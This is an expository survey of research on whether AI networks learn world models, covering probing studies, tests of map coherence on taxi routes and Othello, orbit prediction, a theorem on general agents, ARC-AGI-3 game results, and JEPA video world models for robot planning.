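The other claim is that language models represent the user. In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues reported that probes could predict a user's age, gender, education and social status from the vectors of a Llama 2 chatbot with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that used only the words of the conversation reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the scores don't show whether the model has an internal representation of the user.

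Some researchers infer internal models from a language model's answers alone. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLMs have "mental" models*, gave leading language models diagrams of pulley systems and asked for the mechanical advantage, the factor by which a system reduces the force needed to lift a load. If four lengths of rope support a weight, a person can lift it with a quarter of the force. The models gave the exact value only slightly more often than chance, but their estimates rose and fell with the true values. Their answers depended on the number of ropes and pulleys, not on irrelevant details such as rope thickness or ceiling height.

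In a second study, the models compared a working system with a fake one made of unconnected parts. They correctly chose the working system as the one with the greater mechanical advantage 84% of the time. Their explanations, however, did not mention that the fake system was disconnected, and often counted supporting ropes as if both systems worked. Robertson and Wolff conclude that models may have internal representations of the whole system that are separate from the reasoning they write out.

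The models could also have given the same answers without registering the missing connections, choosing the working system because it looked more like textbook diagrams. In that case, the explanations would be wrong for the same reason as the underlying analysis. Probes could help distinguish these possibilities. Robertson and Wolff's interpretation would have much stronger support if a probe could read from the vectors whether the parts were connected, and if editing that state reversed the model's choice.

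## Whether the internal models are coherent enough to use

Probes and interventions can show that a network keeps track of some state of the world. To plan, the system must also update that state correctly after each action, recognise the same state when it arrives there by an unusual route, and use the state for tasks that its training did not cover. Researchers who tested small networks on these abilities found that those with nearly perfect predictions often had serious failures. There is also evidence that internal models can be coherent enough to use. A theorem from 2025 shows that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate world model. Between March and September 2026, language models went from failing almost completely to outperforming most people at games whose rules they had to discover for themselves.

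### Two routes to the same corner

In a hypothetical town, sixteen street corners form a four-by-four grid. The columns are labelled A to D from west to east, and the rows 1 to 4 from south to north. Two-way streets join each corner to its neighbours. A taxi starts at A1, and a network trained on lists of turns, such as "north, east, east", predicts which turns the taxi can make next.

Going north and then east takes the taxi to B2, and so does going east and then north. The taxi's possible moves depend only on where it is, so a network with a correct map must allow exactly the same continuations after both histories. Going east twice and then north takes the taxi to C2 instead. A taxi can leave either corner in all four directions, so the next turn alone does not distinguish B2 from C2. But the taxi can go east twice from B2, while from C2 the second turn east would take it out of town.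 The network must therefore allow "east, east" after histories that lead to B2 and rule it out after histories that lead to C2.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, built a test on these requirements. They use "compression" for treating equivalent histories alike and "distinction" for treating different states differently. Let $L(q)$ be the set of continuations that are possible from state $q$, and $L_m(s)$ the set that network $m$ allows after history $s$. The network has recovered the world if

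$$L_m(s) = L(q) \quad \text{for every history } s \text{ that leads to } q$$

The compression test compares pairs of histories that lead to the same state. A pair scores 1 if the network allows the same continuations after both histories and 0 otherwise. The distinction test looks for continuations that end at the first turn possible from one state but not from the other. Among continuations of up to three turns, five separate B2 from C2: "east, east", "north, east, east", "south, east, east", "east, north, east" and "east, south, east". Suppose the network gets "east, east" and "north, east, east" right, allows the other three from both corners, and wrongly rules out "north, north" from C2. It has found two of the five real differences, so its recall is 0.4. Two of the three differences it has drawn are real, so its precision is 0.67.

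A more common check is whether the network's top prediction for the next token is legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network which is always exactly right about the next token has recovered the world, but one that is almost always right may not have. In one variant of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one in seven stores nothing about the board. If the columns hold 1,000 discs each, it still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are seldom full, even though its distinction recall is 0.

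### A map of Manhattan from taxi rides

To try the test on a real city, Vafa and colleagues used the start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides to generate routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They made three sets: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to street lengths, and random walks. They trained networks with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to predict the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. Given new pairs of places, the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time.

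| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks had learned the city by the usual measures, but the one trained on shortest paths treated two routes to the same place alike only about one time in ten, and the one trained on random walks did so half the time. These figures depend partly on a cut-off. A network gives every turn some probability, so the researchers count a turn as possible only if its probability is above 1%. A turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other therefore counts as a difference. The researchers also report results for other cut-offs.

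The researchers then drew the map that the random-walk network's routes implied. Their algorithm kept the real intersections in place and added a false street only when one of the network's routes could not fit on the real streets. The map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. Occasional slips cannot explain this, because when the researchers introduced random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's own, the resulting map stayed much closer to the real one.

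Detours showed what an incoherent map can cost. While a network was giving directions, the researchers sometimes replaced its chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving some valid way to the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid, by the chance of a detour at each turn:

| Training routes | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
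| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths, altered lengths | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of 40-turn routes would include at least one. If the routes were typically about that long, almost any detour was enough to make the networks trained on shortest paths fail. Their training data had no routes in which the taxi went the wrong way. The network trained on random walks was trained mostly on such routes, and it handled detours well even though its map had impossible streets and its compression score was only 0.50. Incoherence on this test therefore suggests that a network may fail at a related task, but does not reliably predict that it will.

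The same contrast appeared in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' two networks, which had both passed the earlier tests of whether they made legal moves and whether probes could recover the board state. The network trained on random legal games scored well on compression and distinction, and it kept making legal moves after its chosen moves were replaced with others. The network trained on championship games scored badly on both measures and began making illegal moves as soon as its chosen moves were replaced.

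They also gave large language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The state is the set of seatings still possible after the statements so far. "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1, C is in seat 3" leave the same single seating, so a model should accept exactly the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but scored 0.21 on compression precision, which measures this consistency. The best compression score among the eight models tested was 0.53, from the largest version of Qwen 1.5. The result shows that a model can give good answers despite incoherent states, but all eight models are now several generations old, so it may not hold for current ones.

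### Orbits without gravity

Kepler found geometrical patterns that predicted where the planets would be. Newton later derived those patterns from laws of motion and gravity, which also applied to problems Kepler's patterns could not address. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits has likewise gone from patterns to laws. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' successive positions. Its predictions for new systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

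The researchers then fine-tuned the network, meaning that they trained it a little further, on a small number of examples of a new quantity. Many rules can fit a few examples. The one that a network settles on reveals its inductive bias, its tendency to extrapolate in some ways and not in others. If the network had learned to represent masses, positions and velocities, a few examples should have been enough for it to learn the gravitational force between two bodies:

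$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The network received the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. The researchers also fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula, to describe its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, does not depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when the researchers applied it to a simple predictor that used the true masses, positions and velocities.

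That comparison favours the simple predictor, because part of the answer is missing from the orbits. A planet's acceleration is the force on it divided by its own mass, so its mass cancels out. A light planet and a heavy one can follow the same path around a much heavier sun while the forces on them differ. To reduce this problem, Vafa and colleagues included two correct force values from each test system in the training examples, so that only the distance varied within a system. They also repeated the experiment on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do depend on both masses. There the search found $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$, which gets the effect of distance wrong, and missing information about mass does not explain that error. In Newton's law the force falls to a quarter when the distance goes from 1 to 2, and by a further factor of 2.25 when it goes from 2 to 3. In the network's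 formula it falls by a factor of 2.72 each time.

The researchers ran a smaller version of the test on three 2025 language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and ten force values, not labeled as forces, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor, even though ten values were enough to find the inverse-square law. Within one solar system the force depends only on the planet's distance from the sun, which the models could calculate from its position. But the experiment covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

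Vafa and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Pablo Lemos and colleagues did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data. Lemos's team used a graph neural network, which passes information between connected objects, and built Newton's laws of motion into its design. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the force did not emerge without such help.

### A bag of heuristics

These failures suggest that a network may rely on many rules of thumb, each good for some inputs, instead of the single model of the situation that a scientist would use. Researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". In 2024 one group described Othello-GPT's internal computations this way, and Nikankin and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about arithmetic in language models. For the sum 47 + 35, for example, one rule might favour answers between 75 and 90, and another might favour answers that end in 2.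 Together they pick out 82, although neither rule computes the sum.

Two different Othello boards can have the same legal moves, and a network trained only to predict legal moves has little reason to tell them apart. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning networks on arbitrary labels for boards and measuring how well the networks separated different ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A network of the type used in language models scored 0.63 for boards with different legal moves but 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to write out the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that had exactly the right set of legal moves.

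Other results in the same study are harder to explain by shortcuts alone. The researchers fine-tuned networks to identify which player had more discs on the board, a task that training on legal moves does not cover. A network already trained on legal moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that training. So the network had learned something about the board from legal moves that helped with a new task. This agrees with the earlier experiments, where editing the board changed the predicted moves.

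A world model can be made of heuristics. Consider the rule "if the opponent has just played C4, and D4 was mine and E4 was theirs, then D4 is now theirs". This rule of thumb covers only one row, but its output is part of the board. A network with enough of these rules has a working model of the board; otherwise the model has gaps. This would explain why the training data matter so much. Random games and random walks contain many odd positions that skilled players and efficient drivers avoid, so a network needs more rules to predict them. It would not explain the orbits, where the network had millions of varied examples and still did not arrive at a single law.

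### When an agent must contain a world model

If varied experience produces better maps, an agent that can do almost anything in an environment might need a complete map. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for environments with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent observes the whole state and always acts the same way given the same history and goal. Every state must also be reachable from every other. A fragile cup violates this last condition because no action can repair it once broken, so this example assumes that a robot receives a new cup after each breakage.

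The goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as picking up a cup, carrying it to the table and returning to the door, and a goal can also offer a choice between sequences. The depth $n$ is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can query the agent's behaviour can then work out an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

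$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a dropped cup breaks with probability 0.8 and $\delta$ is 0.1. With goals of depth 2, the bound is 0.60, which is nearly useless. At depth 51 it is 0.08, and at depth 1,001 it is 0.02. Even for an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate, the bound is 0.06 at depth 1,001.

The method works by offering the agent bets. In a simplified version, the robot presses a red or blue button and then drops ten cups. If it pressed red, it succeeds when at most $k$ cups break, and if it pressed blue, it succeeds when more than $k$ break. A competent robot presses the button with the better chance. At most seven cups break 32% of the time, and at most eight break 62% of the time, so the robot presses blue when $k$ is 7 and red when $k$ is 8. An observer can infer from these choices, without looking inside the robot, that the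 probability of breakage is about 0.8.

Richens and colleagues tried this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. The researchers also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action doesn't need to contain any information about the transition probabilities.

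Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to partially observed environments. But if every state looks the same to the agent, its best behaviour does not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from that behaviour. The paper also notes that the goals in the original proof require the agent to tell which of two events is more likely, not to move around intelligently, and an agent that is good at this has more or less shown that it can estimate probabilities. In these theorems the agent also receives its task as an explicit input. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that observe only their own history, so any information about the world has to be in their memory.

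The theorem uses "contain" in a weak sense. An enormous table listing a good action for every history and goal would satisfy it, because an observer could calculate the transition probabilities from the table's entries. Li and colleagues saw little use in saying that a stored table has a model of noughts and crosses. Richens and colleagues accept that their result shows only that the information is encoded in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. They still consider it stronger than the good regulator theorem of 1970, which is often cited as proof that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. They object that the 1970 theorem can count a policy as a model even if it takes the same action in every state.

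The theorem also doesn't conflict with the taxi experiments. Reaching one destination is a goal of depth 1, where the bound gives no information, and the networks that failed when they had to take detours were not general agents. The theorem implies that a language model able to reach long and varied goals in some environment must encode how that environment works. Experiments have to determine whether a given model is that capable.

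### Planning with a language model

A language model can serve directly as a transition model. Given a written description of the current state and an action, it writes a description of the next state. A planning program can then use these predictions to compare several actions before taking any of them. The language model can also act as the planner and propose actions, or translate the problem into code for a conventional planning program. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) devotes a section to language models as implicit world models.

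Small errors compound in a long rollout. If each predicted state is right 95% of the time and no later step corrects a mistake, a 20-step sequence is entirely right only 36% of the time. This is one reason a high score on single steps is poor evidence that a model can plan. A system that acts in a real environment can limit these errors by replacing each predicted state with what it observes and then planning again. Most agents built from language models work this way, so their success depends as much on learning from observation as on the quality of the model they started with.

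### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests that kind of learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to compare AI with human intelligence, released it in March 2026. It consists of 135 small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo key and the ability to select a cell, and gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player has to explore, build a model that predicts what actions will do, work out what counts as winning, and plan. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on core knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist and can collide, and that some pursue goals.

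The score rewards players for using few actions. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula for a game with $L$ levels of which the player completes the first $k$. Each completed level $l$ earns an efficiency $e_l$, which is the square of the ratio of a person's number of actions to the AI system's, up to a maximum of 1.15. Later levels count for more, and the total cannot exceed what the person's own pace would earn on the same levels:

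$$\text{score} = \frac{2}{L(L+1)}\,\min\left(e_1 + 2e_2 + \dots + k\,e_k,\ \frac{k(k+1)}{2}\right)$$

A system that completes all six levels of a game but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%. If it completes only the first three at that pace, it scores 7%. A system can therefore score low despite a fair amount of success, and people and machines do not face quite the same standard. The human baseline comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

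The best scores rose very quickly:

| 2026 | Model | What the model keeps between turns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at release | official set-up | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | official set-up, which discards its reasoning | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | official set-up | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | its reasoning, with summaries of older material | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | notes that it chooses to write | 62.7% |
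| September | GPT-6 Astra | its reasoning state, with summaries of older material | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from the April revision of the Foundation's paper; the best score in the first reports was 0.37%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The two September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The notes-only result comes from a run with the Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, and the higher result from a run with a harness adapted to features of OpenAI's service.

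A dispute over the choice of harness began in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with its reasoning retained, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepting general settings available to every customer. Accepting those settings seems fair, since a person playing the game doesn't immediately forget why they made a move. The standard harness is still better for comparing companies.

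GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This makes it hard to argue that language models cannot acquire a usable model of an unfamiliar environment. A system cannot be more efficient than people by trying random moves, and Astra probably had not memorized solutions, because the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish the games used for these scores. The Foundation also reports that Astra wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning its moves.

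The taxi and orbit experiments tested what training had left in a network's parameters, but Astra builds at least part of its world model during the game, as rules written in symbols that it can reread and correct. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 98.6% on the adapted one with the same parameters. Much of its performance therefore depends on what it can carry from one turn to the next. Astra's internal vectors might still fail a compression test, and the written rules might make up for that failure.

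Earlier failures may also have had less to do with modelling than they seemed to. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five of the public games in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, although its preview version had scored 0.37% on the original benchmark. The text games are not exact copies, because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial. Completing a level is also easier than completing it efficiently. Still, the result suggests that seeing and locating things on the grid was a large part of the difficulty.

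Training on similar puzzles could also explain the rise. The Foundation believes that such training inflated scores on its two earlier benchmarks. Gemini 3, for example, used the benchmark's colour numbering in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. No comparable result for Astra has appeared, so it is unclear how much of its success would carry over to different kinds of games.

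Even complete success in these games would leave some questions open. The games have few actions, change only when the player moves, and don't require knowing what porcelain is. Each level also has a single goal, so a player could win by modeling only the parts of the game that affect winning. The theorem of Richens and colleagues, by contrast, concerns agents that can reach many different goals in the same environment.

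### Dominoes, proofs and Bohr's atom

Gupta and Pruthi (2026) use three examples in *Beyond World Models* to argue that even a good world model falls short of human understanding. In their view, understanding takes more than tracking objects, their states and the rules of change, though they don't deny that AI systems could understand things.

Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of dominoes that pop back up after falling. Someone sets out 641 dominoes as the input, and the chains test whether 641 has any divisors other than 1 and itself. If it does, a particular row falls. An observer sees that the row stays standing and asks why. One explanation, from a model of the dominoes, is that no neighbouring domino fell, and that no domino next to those fell either. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, which is not a fact about any domino.

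Their second example comes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who distinguished checking a proof from understanding it. A system could treat a proof as a series of states and confirm that each step follows from the last. It might still be unable to identify which step contains the main idea, or explain why anyone would have thought of it. Don Zagier, for example, gave a one-sentence proof that every prime which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, as 13 is the sum of 4 and 9. Many mathematicians can easily verify the proof but struggle to understand it.

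The third concerns Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Karl Popper held that nobody understands this theory without knowing what problem it was meant to solve. The problem was to explain why heated gases give off light only at certain sharp frequencies, and Bohr explained these by the differences in energy between the orbits. A system could simulate the jumps perfectly without having any information about why Bohr proposed them.

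One reply is that a world model can include abstract states. The definition of a state doesn't require it to be the position of a physical object, so "the input is prime" could be a state of the domino computer. Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this reply and answer that if any concept can count as a state, the claim that understanding consists in having a world model explains less and becomes harder to refute.

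Researchers can't add states to their account of a system at will, because they can test whether the system has a state and uses it. Suppose a system has learned from examples which row of dominoes falls for each input. If it represents only the dominoes, it has to simulate the whole cascade for every new number, but if it represents primality, it should predict the outcome for 643, which is prime, and for 645, which is not, without doing so. Its predictions should also carry over to a machine that does the same calculation with marbles, and editing the state for "prime" should reverse its answer.

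The reply works less well for Bohr's atom. The problem Bohr faced is part of the history of physics, so even a perfect model of the atom need not include it. A defender of world models can say that the system needs a second model, of scientists and their problems, or can argue that anyone who predicts every spectral line correctly understands atoms. Many physicists would probably take the second view, and Gupta and Pruthi allow that other accounts of understanding may fit world models better than the ones they chose.

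## World models learned from video and action

Some researchers want to build world models by training networks on video and records of robot movements, rather than starting from text or human concepts. They let training determine which features of a scene the network represents. The best-known advocate of this approach is Yann LeCun, who left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), he describes a world model as something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". At a Paris conference, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

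### Predicting a representation instead of a picture

In 2022, LeCun proposed the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Developers hide part of an image or video and train a network to predict a representation of the hidden part rather than its pixels. Researchers at Meta applied the idea first to images and then to video. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a large video version and its use on robots.

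Suppose a clip shows a cup sliding towards the edge of a table. A program cuts the clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long. A clip of 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels gives 2,048 of them. The program then removes some blocks, such as those that cover the cup in the later frames. The encoder, a network with up to a billion parameters, turns the remaining blocks into vectors. A smaller network, the predictor, receives these vectors along with markers for the missing blocks, and produces a vector for each missing block. Meanwhile a second copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the vectors that the predictor should have produced. Training minimises

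$$\lVert P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \text{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the clip with blocks missing, $y$ is the complete clip, $\Delta_y$ stands for the markers, $E$ is the encoder and $P$ is the predictor. The loss adds up the absolute differences between the corresponding entries of the predicted and target vectors. If the target for a missing block is $(0.5, -1)$ and the predictor produces $(0.25, -0.5)$, that block adds 0.75 to the loss.

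This loss does not include pixels. A network that has to predict pixels must try to place every blade of grass in a field, which nobody could do from the rest of the picture. A JEPA's encoder can leave out the grass and keep what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object. However, some details are important but hard to predict. A hairline crack in the cup is difficult to infer from the surrounding blocks, but it matters to anyone who picks up the cup. Assran and colleagues accept that a world model built on the encoder can use only the information the encoder has kept.

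The predictor also outputs a single prediction even when several outcomes are possible. If a ball balanced on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right, no single vector represents both outcomes. The robot that had to estimate the risk of dropping a cup needed probabilities, which this kind of predictor does not supply. *VJEPA* (2026), where the V stands for "variational" and not "video", replaces the single prediction with a probability distribution. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the evidence for this version so far consists of theory and toy experiments.

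### Collapse

The loss has a trivial solution, which researchers call collapse. If the encoder turns every block of every video into $(0, 0)$, the predictor can always output $(0, 0)$ and the loss is zero. A network that predicts pixels can't reach zero loss this way because its targets come from the camera, whereas a JEPA produces its own.

V-JEPA 2 has two defences. The marker sg in the formula, for "stop-gradient", means that each training step treats the target as fixed, so the step moves the prediction towards the target and never the target towards the prediction. The second encoder also changes slowly, because its parameters $\bar\theta$ are a running average of the first encoder's:

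$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\,\bar\theta + (1-m)\,\theta$$

If $m$ is 0.999, the second encoder's weights move a thousandth of the way towards the first's at each step. The trivial solution still has zero loss, but training does not usually converge to it.

Other methods penalise collapse directly. *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (Fang, 2026) summarises two of them. VICReg adds a penalty when any entry of the vectors varies too little across inputs. LeJEPA pushes the vectors towards a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. Randall Balestriero and LeCun, who published LeJEPA in 2025, prove that, under their assumptions, this distribution minimises the expected error on later tasks.

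Fang's own experiment shows a related kind of collapse developing during training. A simulated agent wandered at random around an empty room on a grid, and a small network learned to predict its own next internal vector from the current one and the agent's action. The loss also had a term that pulled all the vectors towards the same standard distribution. When that term had a weight of 0.1, a probe could at first read the agent's direction with 61% accuracy. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four directions, and the average distance between vectors had shrunk to zero. With a weight of 0.001, accuracy ended at about 65%.

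Fang concludes that physical geometry organises what such a network learns, without language. The effect is real but small. A probe on an untrained encoder already reached 55%, and the correlation between distances in the latent space and distances in the room rose from 0.03 before training to only 0.14 after it. Neither term in the loss rewards the network for keeping different places apart, and even in a successful run the average distance between vectors fell from 0.029 to 0.002. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the danger of collapse than of what random exploration can teach a well-designed model.

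### Planning a movement

V-JEPA 2 learns to fill in missing blocks but takes no action as input, so it is not a transition model. Assran and colleagues first trained the encoder on 22 million samples, including more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. Each frame comes with seven numbers that give the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and the action is the change in these numbers over the next quarter of a second. The recordings include failures, and the training uses no labels for the task or for success. Collapse is not a risk at this stage because the encoder is frozen.

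The robot receives its goal as a photograph, for example of the cup on the far side of the table. The encoder turns the photograph into a representation $z_g$ and the current camera image into $z$. If $s$ is the state of the gripper, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

$$\mathcal{E}(a_1, \dots, a_T) = \lVert P_\phi(a_1, \dots, a_T;\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

The planner draws 800 random movements, predicts the outcome of each, and keeps those with the shortest distance between the predicted outcome and the goal. It then draws another 800 from a distribution around the best ones. After ten rounds, the robot makes the movement at the centre of the final distribution, takes a new picture and plans again. In one test, the correct movement was about 10 cm, but the movement predicted to end nearest the goal was about 5 cm in the same direction. An error like this does little harm when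 the robot checks its position after every step.

The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded movements, and with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that they adapted to predict the results of actions. Each figure for Octo combines 20 trials, ten per laboratory, and the Cosmos comparison used ten trials in one laboratory.

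| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Cosmos, one lab | V-JEPA 2, same lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

Cosmos needed four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds and considered ten times as many possibilities. V-JEPA 2's advantage on the cup is large enough to be credible despite the small number of trials, but smaller differences are not reliable. For example, the table shows that the robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one. The extra photographs in the longer task may have helped, or the difference may be due to chance.

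For the longer task, people supplied three photographs: the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The planner worked towards each in turn for a set number of steps. In the comparison with Cosmos, it looked only one action ahead. People had therefore already done most of what would normally count as planning, and the model worked out which small movement would bring the scene closer to the next photograph. Assran and colleagues say that longer plans are difficult because errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. They also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked, because the model has to infer from the image which way the arm will move.

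Tests of the encoder alone show what it learned from video. On clips distinguishable only by motion, a probe on V-JEPA 2 identified the action 77.3% of the time, compared with 50.7% for DINOv2, an encoder trained on still images. DINOv2 was slightly better on ordinary photographs of objects. The two had different training data, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Another test involved predicting what a person in a kitchen would do one second later, with five guesses among more than 3,500 possible actions. V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7%, compared with 27.6% for the previous best system. Its accuracy fell for predictions further ahead.

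V-JEPA 2 clearly has sensorimotor grounding, because its representations come from video and, in the robot version, are linked to movement. This doesn't settle whether any of them refer to objects such as cups. Under Coelho Mollo and Millière's selection theory, an internal state must have the function of tracking cups to refer to them, but training preserved V-JEPA 2's states because they helped predict other internal states. Someone who thinks the states do refer to cups could reply that cups explain why those predictions succeed, just as the pieces explain why a network can predict moves in a board game. The robot version doesn't strengthen the case much, because neither the encoder nor the predictor was ever updated based on whether a cup ended up in the right place.

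### Successors and AMI Labs

Much of the later work removes parts of this recipe. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which LeCun co-authored, trains a JEPA end to end from pixels, without a frozen encoder. *LeVJEPA* (2026) aims to train video encoders without the usual defences against collapse, and *LeWAM* (2026) trains the world model and the choice of actions together. Meta's V-JEPA 2.1 keeps the original approach but represents in more detail where things are in the image, according to *JEPA-WAM* (2026).

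There is also some evidence about why the approach works. *From Generation to Simulation* cites an analysis which found that planning depends on combining actions as an input with prediction in representation space. It also cites probing experiments in which training a video model to predict, rather than to reconstruct its input, made its vectors informative about actions. But a model can receive actions and still learn only which movements tend to accompany which scenes. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) examines when actions as an input are enough for a JEPA to learn causes.

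AMI Labs itself has released little. When it announced $1.03 billion in funding at a $3.5 billion valuation in March 2026, it had no product or research results in its own name, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would start with fundamental research, and Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that it plans to release code openly. In September, TechCrunch reported that the company was still in a "research and building phase". LeCun and his colleagues have continued to publish papers, but he is also a professor at New York University, so these papers are not necessarily the company's work.

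### Models that generate what a camera would record

Other developers train world models to produce the scene itself. Fei-Fei Li of World Labs says that such models learn "the statistical structure of space and time", including how a garden looks from an angle that no camera has captured. The company's product Marble generates three-dimensional places that users can explore. In September 2026 World Labs introduced a model that will power future versions of Marble. According to the company's *Atlas* (2026), the model works with text, images, video and three-dimensional structure, and generates up to a minute of video while the user controls the camera. It can also reconstruct a real place from photographs, and developers can then train robots in the copy.

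Google DeepMind's Genie models let the user act in the scenes they generate. The first Genie, from 2024, learned from videos of games, with no record of which buttons the players had pressed. One part of the network compared successive frames and summarised the change between them as one of eight codes. A second part predicted the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. Since eight codes cannot describe a whole picture, they came to represent changes that could not be predicted from the earlier frames, such as whether the character jumped or moved left. A user could then control the character by choosing a code at each step.

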